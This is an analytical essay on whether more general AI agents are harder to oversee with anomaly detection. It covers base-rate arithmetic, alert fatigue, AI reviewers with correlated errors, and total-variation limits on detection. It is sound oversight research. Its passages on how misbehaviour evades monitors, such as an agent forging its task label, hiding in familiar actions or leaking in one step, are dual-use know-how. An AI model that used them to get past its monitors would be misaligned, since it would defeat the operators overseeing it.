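# Does greater generality in AI agents erode anomaly-based oversight?

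## What is anomaly-based oversight, and why might generality threaten it?

Anomaly-based oversight fits a statistical model to records of a system's normal behaviour and raises an alarm when later behaviour departs from it. Computer security researchers developed the method in the 1980s to detect intruders and dishonest insiders, and companies now apply it to AI agents. It is attractive mainly because nobody has to list the bad actions in advance, but it requires normal behaviour to be regular enough to learn. An agent that does many kinds of work will often do something new for a good reason, and the monitor may be unable to tell that from misbehaviour. If so, agents would become harder to oversee in this way as they become more general.

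### Agents, tool calls and trajectories

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that even the leading companies differ, with OpenAI emphasizing the independent completion of tasks and Anthropic emphasizing the language model's control over its own process and tools. For monitoring, it is enough to define an AI agent as a program in which a language model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a mailbox search or a database query, and a tool call is one use of that function with its inputs. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of steps in one run, including tool calls and their results. *TrajAD* (2026), a paper on finding faults in agent runs, describes the process as interleaved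 reasoning, tool use and feedback from the environment.

Suppose a company runs two agents. One only processes invoices. It opens a PDF from a mailbox, reads the supplier and the amount, looks up the purchase order and queues a payment. Its trajectories are four or five calls long and look similar. The other is a general office agent that handles invoices when asked, but also books travel, reconciles spreadsheets, drafts contracts and writes scripts to rename files.

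### How an anomaly monitor works

The monitor first has to record behaviour, and it can do so at different points in the system. *TraceAegis* (2025), a detector for language-model agents, relies only on the order of tool calls and each tool's inputs and outputs, because companies often cannot access an agent's prompts or internal reasoning. A network gateway can log all of this data, but the record can be incomplete. When the office agent runs a script of its own, the trajectory may show a single call while the script opens hundreds of files. *AgentSpy* (2026) observes execution from outside the agent's process to capture what such scripts do.

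Next, the monitor turns the record into features, meaning quantities or categories that it can compare across runs. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance for customers of Amazon's cloud service, suggests tracking outbound email volume for a customer-support agent, commands executed for a coding agent, and query volume for a data-analysis agent. A bad choice of features is hard to repair later, because the monitor cannot flag a departure that its features do not capture.

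The monitor scores new behaviour against a baseline, a model of normal behaviour. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a security system that keeps a baseline for each identity (a person, device, service or job) and applies two simple tests. The first flags any pairing that never occurred during learning, such as a service reading a dataset it had not read before. The second computes a z-score, the number of standard deviations between a volume of activity and its usual value. If the invoice agent normally opens 40 files an hour, with a standard deviation of 5, an hour with 70 files has a z-score of 6.

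A monitor typically takes days, and sometimes weeks, to learn its baseline, according to the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* from the US standards institute NIST (2007). (NIST later drafted a revision but retired it, so the 2007 text stands.) The guide gives an example that is important for agents. If a maintenance job that moves large files once a month doesn't run during the training period, the monitor raises an alert the next time it does. This is benign novelty, meaning legitimate behaviour that is absent from, or rare in, the data behind the baseline.

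Once it has a baseline, the monitor gives each new run $x$ an anomaly score $s(x)$ and raises an alarm when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The operator chooses $\tau$. Raising it reduces false alarms but lets more misbehaviour pass.

An alarm only marks a run as unusual, so someone has to investigate. For severe anomalies, AWS recommends automating part of the response by saving a snapshot of the agent's memory and open sessions, revoking its credentials, and switching dependent workflows to a fallback. This contains a rogue agent within minutes, but it also makes false alarms more disruptive because they now halt legitimate work. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unauthorised agents on company computers, makes a similar point. A false positive takes up a few minutes of a security analyst's time, but if the response is a notice that a user must acknowledge, it interrupts someone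 who did nothing wrong.

### Rules, specifications and anomalies

Security staff have two other ways to catch misbehaviour. They can write rules, also called signatures, that match known attacks. For the invoice agent, a rule might raise an alarm on any payment to an account on a fraud blacklist. They can also write a specification of what the system may do and flag everything else. The invoice agent's specification might allow it to read one mailbox, query purchase orders and queue payments to registered suppliers.

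Sekar, Gupta and colleagues compared the approaches for attacks on computer networks in *Specification-based Anomaly Detection* (2002). Rules detect known attacks accurately but fail on new ones. NIST gives the example of a rule that looks for a malicious attachment named "freepics.exe", which an attacker can evade by renaming the file "freepics2.exe". Specifications cover legitimate behaviour even if nobody has observed it yet, so they avoid the false alarms that novelty causes, but they take a long time to write. Anomaly detection saves that labour and can catch new attacks, but it raises false alarms because real systems often do legitimate things they have not done before.

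Sekar and colleagues then combined the last two. They wrote state machines for network protocols by hand and had the software learn only the statistics of how traffic moved through them. For instance, an attacker probing a network for machines sends packets to addresses that do not exist, which causes a burst of timeouts. On a standard set of test attacks from 1999, their system caught every probing and denial-of-service attack within its scope, with an average of 5.5 false alarms a day. They acknowledged doubts about how realistic the test data were.

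This was possible because network protocols have published standards, from which a person can write down the permitted actions. The invoice agent has something close to a standard in the company's payment procedure, but the office agent has no equivalent. Anyone who tried to specify "help with whatever the office needs" would end up either forbidding useful work or permitting nearly everything. So generality is a problem for specifications too, which is part of why anomaly detection looks tempting for general agents.

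### Denning's premise

Anomaly detection assumes that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally, so abnormal patterns of use can reveal security violations. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning stated this premise in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). In one of her examples, an intruder with a stolen password might log in at an odd hour and browse through directories, whereas the account's owner would be editing and compiling programs. In another, an employee leaking documents might send them to a printer that the employee doesn't normally use.

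Anomaly detection is appealing for AI agents because nobody has a complete catalogue of the ways they can go wrong. The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect a loss of control over AI, converged on it as the most practical method. One considered it the best available approach to threats that nobody has seen before. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* goes further, calling behaviour-based detection the only way to see an attack that uses legitimate tools and valid credentials. A misbehaving agent would usually have both, because the company issued them. But "only" seems too strong, since a specification would also catch the invoice agent using its valid credentials to pay an unregistered supplier.

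According to the interviews, however, generic anomaly detection has a mixed record in ordinary cybersecurity, and human-written signatures have historically worked better. The expert who favoured anomaly detection also warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into normal activity.

Denning also assumes only that misuse looks abnormal. For the alarms to be useful, a worthwhile share of what looks abnormal must also be misuse, which doesn't follow from that assumption. This may be roughly true of the invoice agent, which has few good reasons to do anything new. It is less likely to be true of the office agent, which has good reasons to do something new every week.

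### Measuring a monitor

Four measures describe how well a monitor performs. In a test with 100 misbehaving runs and 100 legitimate ones, a monitor might flag 90 of the misbehaving runs and 10 of the legitimate ones.

- The true-positive rate is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags, here 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate runs that it flags, here 10%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real misbehaviour: 90 out of 100, or 90%. In actual use, where misbehaviour is much rarer than in this test, precision would be far lower.
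- AUROC is the probability that the monitor scores a random bad run above a random good one. The test contains 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs, and if the bad run has the higher score in 9,500 of them, the AUROC is 0.95. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

Unlike the first three, AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to whether one would be usable in practice, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones no operator would choose.

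### Generality, capability and autonomy

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines generality as an agent's ability to operate effectively across different roles, contexts and tasks. It grades generality from G.0 to G.5, where a G.1 agent has a single speciality and a G.5 agent covers the whole range of human cognitive tasks. Capability is how well an agent does a given task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent as capable if it performs well on benchmarks, and defines autonomy separately, as the extent to which the agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. A very capable agent therefore has little autonomy if it must ask before every action, and an agent whose only tool is a calculator can be highly autonomous if it runs unsupervised.

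Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores for four systems show that autonomy and generality do not always rise together. Waymo's self-driving car has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 (level 4 versus level 2) but less generality (level 2 versus level 3). AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, has the same autonomy as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools but less generality (level 1 versus level 3).

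The distinction matters because capability and autonomy could affect a monitor differently. An invoice agent that gets better at its job makes fewer failed attempts, which should make its normal behaviour more uniform and oversight easier. With more autonomy, fewer people check each step, so more depends on the monitor, but autonomy alone does not make the agent's behaviour more varied.

The definitions overlap somewhat, because "operate effectively" makes some capability part of generality. A baseline also reflects only what an agent does in use, not everything it could do. For example, a model that can handle any office task but is connected only to the invoice mailbox would still produce a narrow, learnable record. Generality here therefore covers both the range of work an agent can do and the range it is given.

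### The erosion argument

The case that generality undermines anomaly-based oversight has four premises:

1. A more general agent does more kinds of things.
2. More of its legitimate behaviour is therefore new to the baseline.
3. Behaviour that is new to the baseline raises alarms, whether or not anything is wrong.
4. Operators cannot investigate all those alarms, so they loosen the threshold, and misbehaviour gets through.

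Suppose each of the two agents reads the payroll table and emails a file to an outside address. The invoice agent has never done this before, so an alarm is clearly right. But the office agent sent salary figures to a pay consultancy last month and to a pension adviser last week, both at a manager's request, and both recipients were new at the time. If its third file is going to a thief, the monitor needs a signal other than newness to distinguish it from the first two.

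A little arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. Let $n$ be the share of legitimate runs that are new to the baseline, $a$ the chance that the monitor flags such a run, and $b$ the chance that it flags a familiar one. Then

$$\text{false-positive rate} = n\,a + (1-n)\,b.$$

With the invented values $a$ = 60% and $b$ = 0.5%, the invoice agent's false-positive rate is about 1.1% if 1% of its legitimate runs are new. The office agent's rate is 12.4% if 20% of its legitimate runs are new, even though the monitor and threshold are the same.

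Premise 1 is close to true by definition for an agent that people actually use broadly. Counting the tools, data sources and types of task in a month of usage logs would settle whether it holds in a given case.

Premise 2 follows less directly than its "therefore" suggests. An agent that has done each of 500 kinds of task a thousand times will show a monitor very little that is new. Novelty depends on whether new kinds of work keep arriving. To estimate $n$, one would fit a baseline on one period and count the later legitimate runs that contain something absent from it, though even a narrow agent's normal behaviour shifts over time.

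The strongest support for premise 3 comes from ordinary computer security. Sekar and colleagues attribute anomaly detection's false alarms to legitimate behaviour the detector has not seen before, and the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* warns of many false positives "especially in more diverse or dynamic environments". Neither source measures how fast false alarms increase with diversity. The effect also depends on which features the monitor tracks. If it tracks only calls per hour, it may not react at all when the office agent moves from invoices to travel. A direct test would train a detector on some types of task, then compare its false-positive rate on legitimate runs of those types with its rate on legitimate runs of new types.

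The argument depends most on premise 4. Loosening the threshold makes the monitor miss little additional misbehaviour if misbehaviour scores far above harmless novelty, but much more if their scores overlap. A test of this premise would plant the same misbehaviour in a narrow and a broad agent and compare their monitors' true-positive rates at the same false-positive rate.

Instead of loosening the monitor, operators can also use separate baselines. AWS advises one for each agent, because a coding agent and an agent that answers questions from documents have very different normal patterns. The office agent does both jobs and also books flights, so a single baseline for it blends the patterns that AWS advises separating. A baseline for each task would be the natural fix, provided the monitor has a trustworthy way to identify which task the agent is supposed to be doing.

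## How many false alarms can an anomaly monitor afford?

In the earlier test, half of the 200 runs were bad, and 90% of the monitor's alarms were real. If a company used the same monitor where only one run in 10,000 is bad, fewer than one in 1,000 of its alarms would be real. So the acceptable number of false alarms depends heavily on how rare misbehaviour is. It also depends on who or what has to check the alarms.

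### Precision and the base rate

Let π be the base rate, the share of all runs that are misbehaviour. Out of $N$ runs, $N\pi$ are harmful, and the monitor flags a share TPR (the true-positive rate) of them. The other $N(1-\pi)$ are legitimate, and it flags a share FPR (the false-positive rate) of those. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms cancels $N$ and gives Bayes' rule for precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}.$$

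Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, of which 10 are harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones. The table shows what happens at different false-positive rates.

| False-positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9 | about 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 9 | about 9 | 50% |

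At a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor raises about 111 false alarms for every real one. For half the alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 legitimate runs. Catching more of the harmful runs would barely improve precision, the share of alarms that are real. If the monitor caught all 10 harmful runs at a 1% false-positive rate, precision would rise only from 0.9% to 1%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would almost double it.

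From the first row to the second, the false-positive rate triples from 1% to 3%. If new kinds of task caused that increase, the company would get 2,000 more false alarms a day and no more true ones. Better detection couldn't keep the same share of alarms real, because the true-positive rate would also have to triple, from 90% to an impossible 270%. At the invented false-positive rates used earlier, about one alarm in 120 would be real for the invoice agent (1.1%) and one in 1,400 for the office agent (12.4%).

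This assumes the base rate stays the same. An agent with more tools has more ways to go wrong, so broader work might produce more misbehaviour. If harmful runs tripled along with the false-positive rate, precision would barely change, but staff would have three times as many alarms to check.

### Axelsson's argument

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to computer security. He imagined a small site with a few dozen computers that logs 1,000,000 records and suffers two intrusions a day. He assumed that each intrusion touches about 10 records, so he grouped the log into 100,000 events, two of them intrusive. Even a detector that catches every intrusion then needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises 100 false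 alarms a day, and about 2% of its alarms are real. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector more than the ability to recognize intrusions does.

Axelsson then compared published test results with this requirement. Some rule-based detectors came close to meeting it. The anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times too high, though he found only one suitable study of them, from 1993.

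He also noticed a flaw in a large US military test of rule-based detectors. The testers introduced new attacks but, he suspected, kept the same kind of background traffic, so the test didn't measure how the detectors handled new but harmless traffic. A test of agent monitors with the same flaw would miss the false alarms that generality is supposed to cause.

Axelsson acknowledged that his result depends on the unit of analysis, which matters for agents too. If a run contains 50 tool calls and the monitor scores each call separately, a false-positive rate of 0.009% per run allows only about one false alarm per 550,000 calls. Grouping events can also help the monitor, because an intruder who uses a stolen account for weeks leaves far more evidence than one who strikes once. Axelsson accepted that his scenario better fits a single attack. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*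 builds on a similar idea by analysing policies that wait before responding to a signal. Waiting is less useful when an agent starts a new kind of legitimate work, because that can also set off repeated alarms.

### What people do with mostly false alarms

Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a survey of security operations centres (SOCs, the teams that handle a company's security alarms), reports that a thorough investigation takes about 75 minutes on average. At 0.9% precision, finding one harmful run in the example would take about 140 hours of work, which might be worthwhile if the run is stealing the payroll. But the company would need nearly 160 analysts working eight-hour days to check every alarm, and about 470 if the false-positive rate tripled. Even at 10 minutes an alarm, it would need 21 analysts, or 63 at the tripled rate.

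People also stop taking alarms seriously when too many are false. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but studies of power stations and other industrial plants suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. Twenty years later, *Cry Wolf* (2020), which introduced a platform for such experiments, still identified only a few on security analysts.

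Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. Interviewees described checking alarms as tedious, and the paper warns that it can lead to burnout and desensitization. It cites the 2013 theft of customer data from the US retailer Target. The company's new malware detector raised an alarm, a team in Bangalore passed it to Minneapolis, and nobody acted on it.

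According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most of these false positives are "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detects what it was designed to detect but the activity has a legitimate explanation. One customer sold a type of table whose name matched a database command, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. In another case, analysts investigated heavy traffic between two companies until they learned that one had just bought the other. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine-learning tools, so this evidence is mostly about rule-based tools. Still, the situation is similar when an anomaly monitor correctly flags an agent doing something new for a good reason, and the analyst needs to know about the business to dismiss the alarm.

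An earlier interview study, which Alahmadi and colleagues discuss, found that SOC staff did not consider false positives a major problem. The distinction between benign triggers and faulty alarms may explain some of the disagreement. But benign triggers also take time to check, so they still count as false positives when a company works out how many analysts it needs.

Security teams leave many alerts unchecked. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports a survey of 1,450 security professionals in which 63% of alerts went unaddressed. CIO Dive reports a 2026 survey of 649 practitioners in which companies received an average of 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* reports a lower share of ignored alerts, nearly a third, in a survey of 250 people. Security vendors commissioned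 or ran all three surveys, so the exact numbers deserve some suspicion.

In the third survey, two in five respondents said they had switched off a rule that produced too many alerts, or had considered it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found that in collections of detection rules, the exceptions staff add to silence false alarms tend to accumulate and persist. A team that adds an exception for each new kind of work its agents do could end up with many permanent blind spots.

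The best experimental evidence involving agents concerns permission prompts, where a user approves or rejects an agent's next action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, and one prompt in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for its own automated check, and the testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects. Permission prompts differ from anomaly alarms, but in both cases a person has to find a rare danger among many harmless cases.

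### Adding an automated reviewer

A second AI system could reduce the number of alarms people have to read by examining each flagged run and passing on only the suspicious ones. Suppose it keeps 90% of true alarms and clears 99% of false ones. Of the 9 true and 1,000 false alarms in the example, about 8 true and 10 false ones would remain. Precision would rise from 0.9% to about 45%, and one person could review the remaining alarms in a few days at most, or in three hours at 10 minutes per alarm.

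Anthropic uses two stages of checks in Claude Code, though they compare actions with written criteria rather than look for anomalies. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and the same model then re-examines them with more careful reasoning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the second stage cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by employees. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% on a small test set of 52 cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions. The second stage therefore clears about 95% of false alarms and keeps about 89% of true ones. If those rates carried over to the example, 8 true and 47 false alarms would remain. That would be a large improvement, but precision would still be only 15%.

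Anthropic also makes each false alarm less disruptive. A blocked agent can look for a safer way to do its task, and a person is called in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A company can tolerate more false alarms if most of them only make the agent try again.

The calculation that leaves 10 false alarms assumes that the reviewer is no more likely to misjudge a legitimate run that the monitor flagged than one it didn't. That is doubtful, because the monitor flags runs for being unusual, and unusual runs may confuse the reviewer too.

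Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 runs are legitimate but new to the baseline. The monitor flags 800 of these and 200 of the familiar ones, which gives the same 1,000 false alarms. The reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of new legitimate runs but only 0.4% of familiar ones. Its error rate over all legitimate runs is still about 1%, so someone who tested it on ordinary work would expect it to clear 99% of false alarms. But among the flagged runs, it wrongly confirms 240 of the 800 new ones and about one of the 200 familiar ones. That leaves 241 false alarms instead of 10, and precision is about 3%. If broader work tripled the number of new runs, about 720 false alarms would remain.

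The 30% figure is invented, but research on AI judges gives good reason to doubt independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked language models which of two responses was better and compared their mistakes. Ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were each 91–93% accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two earlier papers, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

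Using a different type of system for the second stage may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialized decision models shared many errors, and that passing cases from one to the other gained little. However, Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open ones, compared with 0.42 between leading models from different companies. None of these studies tested a statistical anomaly monitor followed by a language model, and that pair might share fewer errors.

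What the reviewer can see probably matters more. If it has only the monitor's record of tool calls, it has little evidence for judging whether the office agent should have emailed salary figures to an unfamiliar address. If it can also read the manager's request, it may be able to clear the run immediately. It can still make mistakes, though. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user had said authorized the action.

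### Reviewing a fixed number of runs

A company can also rank each day's runs by anomaly score and have staff review the top $k$, where $k$ is the number they have time for. If they have time to review 200 out of 100,000 runs, they read the most unusual 0.2%. This is equivalent to replacing a fixed threshold with one that moves every day to keep the number of alarms constant.

Broader work then no longer increases the workload, but it can push misbehaviour down the list. Suppose a harmful run ranks about 101st, behind 100 legitimate runs, and someone reads it. If the number of legitimate runs above it triples, it falls to about 301st and goes unread. The useful measure is the share of harmful runs that reach the top $k$, and a company that only counts alarms would not notice that share falling.

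Ranking alerts by likely damage as well as unusualness would help protect against the worst cases, but low-priority alerts can be real too. The Hacker News (2026) reports an estimate that the average organization leaves about 54 real threats a year uninvestigated because its team has no time for them. Staff could use some of their reviews on randomly chosen runs to estimate what the ranking misses. But if 1 in 10,000 runs is harmful, 20 random reviews a day would find a harmful run only about once every 500 days, even if reviewers recognized every one they saw.

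## When is legitimate novelty impossible to tell from misbehaviour?

No algorithm can separate two runs that leave identical records, even if one sends salary figures to a pension adviser and the other sends them to a thief. Usually the records of legitimate and harmful runs overlap without being identical. This overlap limits how accurately any monitor can tell them apart, and the overlap can grow as an agent takes on more kinds of work.

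### The best possible test

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a legitimate run produces the record $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that a harmful run does. An operator who knew both would do best to flag the runs with the highest likelihood ratio, $q(x)/p(x)$. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test catches more misbehaviour at the same false-positive rate. Flagging a record adds $p(x)$ to the false-positive rate and $q(x)$ to the detection rate, so an operator with a fixed limit on false positives should start with the records where $q(x)$ is largest relative to $p(x)$.

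An anomaly monitor has only an estimate of $p$ from the baseline, and it flags records for which this estimate is low. This produces the same ranking as the likelihood ratio if $q$ is the same for every record. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point to this reading of anomaly scores, in which the missing $q$ is uniform. The monitor therefore works best if misbehaviour is equally likely to take any form.

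Legitimate novelty can often be told from misbehaviour by comparing how common an action is in harmful and legitimate runs. Suppose 0.1% of the office agent's legitimate runs download a calendar of public holidays and 1% change a supplier's bank details, while the shares among harmful runs are 0.01% and 30%. An anomaly monitor ranks the download as more suspicious because it is rarer in legitimate runs. But the likelihood ratio (harmful to legitimate) is 0.1 for the download and 30 for the bank change, so the best test ranks the bank change as more suspicious.

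### A limit on every monitor

Even the best test makes mistakes if $p$ and $q$ overlap. The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart they are:

$$\text{TV} = 1 - \sum_x \min\{p(x),\, q(x)\}.$$

The sum is the overlap between legitimate and harmful runs. The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if both kinds of run produce every record equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same record. The overlap depends on what the detector observes, and a more sophisticated detector that observes the same things cannot remove it. Schnell (2026) explains this in *Who Wrote This?* for software that detects AI-written text.

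TV is also the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to any set of records. The records that a monitor flags are one such set. A harmful run falls in it with a probability equal to the true-positive rate (TPR), and a legitimate run with a probability equal to the false-positive rate (FPR). Therefore

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le \text{TV}.$$

A test that flags every record with $q(x) > p(x)$ reaches this limit exactly.

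Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a bound on AUROC, which is the area under a graph of TPR against FPR. The curve cannot rise above the line FPR + TV. That leaves an empty triangle in the top left corner, with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting its area from 1 gives

$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{(1-\text{TV})^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}.$$

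They were concerned that language models would imitate people ever more closely, so the total variation distance would shrink and detection would become unreliable. In rough estimates for four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, the larger models' text was closer to human text. The bound applies to any two distributions, so it covers agents too.

Catching 90% of misbehaviour at a false-positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89, and even that may not be enough if a company can tolerate only a much lower false-positive rate. Suppose the scores of legitimate and harmful runs follow two bell curves of equal width, with a TV of 0.9. One threshold catches 95% of harmful runs and flags 5% of legitimate ones, which is the largest gap that a TV of 0.9 allows. At the false-positive rate of 0.009% from the earlier example, the same monitor would catch only about 32% of harmful runs.

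### An example with ten types of action

In a simple example, an agent takes one action per run, chosen from ten types, and misbehaviour is equally likely to use any of them. A narrow agent's legitimate work uses two of the types equally often, and a general agent's uses eight. The overlap between legitimate work and misbehaviour is the sum, across all types, of the smaller of each type's two probabilities, and the total variation distance (TV) is one minus the overlap. For the narrow agent, each of the two shared types has probability 0.5 in legitimate work and 0.1 in misbehaviour, so the overlap is 0.2 and TV is 0.8. For the general agent, each of the eight shared types has probabilities 0.125 and 0.1, so the overlap is 0.8 and TV is 0.2.

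| | Narrow agent | General agent | General agent, task known |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Upper bound on AUROC | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Best achievable AUROC | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Misbehaviour caught with no false alarms | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The best achievable AUROC is below the bound because the bound allows the true-positive rate to rise as fast as the false-positive rate. Here, once the monitor flags the two types that the general agent never uses, flagging a third adds 12.5 points to the false-positive rate but only 10 to the true-positive rate.

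In the company with 100,000 runs a day, 10 of them harmful, the monitor would catch about 8 harmful runs if all the agents were narrow and 2 if they were all general. To catch 3 from the general agents, it would have to raise about 12,500 false alarms a day, so the operator would almost certainly accept the misses.

The general agent is hard to monitor even under conditions that favour anomaly detection. Misbehaviour is uniform, so the anomaly score is the best possible test, and the baseline is complete, so there is no benign novelty. The only difficulty is that most of what misbehaviour would do is also part of the agent's ordinary work.

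However, the result depends on which types misbehaviour uses. If it used only the ninth and tenth, which neither agent legitimately uses, TV would be 1 for both agents, and generality would not make misbehaviour harder to detect. If it used only the narrow agent's two types, equally often, TV for that agent would be 0. An invoice agent that pays a forged invoice is close to this case. It follows its usual steps, so a monitor of its tool calls would miss the fraud however narrow the agent is.

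TV for the general agent would then be 0.75, because only a quarter of its legitimate runs use those two types. That would help little in practice, because the best test would flag a quarter of all legitimate runs. An anomaly monitor couldn't detect the difference, since all eight types are equally familiar.

Generality weakens anomaly-based oversight most when an agent's legitimate work expands to include actions that misbehaviour would also require, such as an office agent reading the payroll table.

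### Adding the task

Now suppose the general agent's work consists of four equally common tasks, each using its own two types of action, and the monitor has a record of the assigned task. The monitor can then use a conditional baseline, which defines normal behaviour separately for each task. Within any one task, legitimate work uses two types of action and misbehaviour still uses all ten, so TV returns to 0.8. The agent is as general as before, but the monitor can now flag a payment made during a travel booking.

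Extra context can never lower the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates that any rule can achieve. A monitor could always ignore the extra information and apply the old rule. But extra context may not raise TV either. For example, knowing the day of the week would leave a TV of 0.2 unchanged if neither legitimate work nor misbehaviour varied by day.

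The gain also disappears if a misbehaving agent can choose its own task label. To make a payment, for example, it could record its task as "invoices". In the ten-type example, it could find a matching label for eight of the ten types, so TV would fall back to 0.2. The label therefore has to come from a source the agent can't alter.

More context can make a real monitor worse, though not an ideal one, when the operator splits the data into a separate baseline for each context. With four baselines, each has about a quarter of the data. If the operator also splits them by user and department, some will contain only a handful of runs, and much legitimate work will look new.

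A monitor without context can perform acceptably on average but very poorly on one kind of work. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) treats human writing as a family of distributions, one for each kind of writer. If a detector must keep its false-positive rate low for every group, the group whose writing is closest to AI text limits how much AI text it can catch. The same would hold for an agent that sometimes tests the company's security. Those legitimate runs look like attacks, so a monitor without context must either flag many of them or let many attacks through.

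Schnell describes a 2023 case in which seven AI-text detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. Another research team built detectors for essays from one standardized exam and reported near-perfect results, with no evidence of bias against non-native writers. That fits the case for conditional baselines, but the two studies used different detectors and essays, so the narrower setting may not explain all the improvement.

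### Longer records

A monitor can also wait for more evidence. If every step of a run is harmful and the steps are independent, the general agent's monitor misses the misbehaviour only when all $n$ steps use the eight familiar types. The overlap is then $0.8^n$, and

$$\text{TV} = 1 - 0.8^n.$$

After ten steps TV is about 0.89. It takes eight steps to pass the 0.8 that the narrow agent's monitor gets from one.

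In reply to Sadasivan and colleagues, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) argued in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that enough samples will separate human from machine text unless the two have identical distributions. They put the number of samples needed for a given AUROC on the order of $1/\text{TV}^2$, where TV is the total variation distance for a single sample, so halving the distance can quadruple the number required. The ten-type example needs fewer samples because a single action of an unused type is conclusive.

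Their experiments support this. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. They also estimated that the best possible AUROC rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. The second result probably exaggerates the gain, because most six-word sequences occur only once in a small collection, which makes any two collections look different.

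Sadasivan and colleagues replied that sentences in a document are correlated and that a detector may not have many samples. Both objections apply to agents. After opening a spreadsheet, an agent will probably make several edits in a row, so ten tool calls may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their own theorem to dependent samples, and it still holds but requires more samples.

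The more serious problem is that a harmful run may contain only one harmful step, as when the office agent leaks the payroll in a single email. If the other nine of ten steps are ordinary work, they look the same in harmful and legitimate runs, and TV stays at 0.2 however long the run is. Longer records are more useful against misbehaviour that has to continue, such as copying a large database in small pieces, but some of the damage still happens while the monitor waits.

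### What a monitor can learn from normal behaviour alone

These limits apply to an operator who knows both $p$ and $q$. A real anomaly monitor has to learn $p$ from examples and has no examples of $q$. Machine-learning researchers study this problem as out-of-distribution detection, in which a system trains on one kind of data and must detect any other kind.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when out-of-distribution detection is possible even with unlimited training data. They called a problem learnable if some algorithm approaches the best available error rate as its training data grow, for every combination of normal and outside distributions under consideration. They proved that if any combination is allowed, the problem is not learnable except in trivial cases.

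The ten-type example helps to show why. Suppose two companies run identical general agents, and misbehaviour always uses the third type of action at one company and the seventh at the other. Both types are part of the agents' normal work, so the two monitors train on the same data and learn the same rule. If misbehaviour is common enough, the best rule flags the third type at the first company and the seventh at the second, so no single rule can be best at both.

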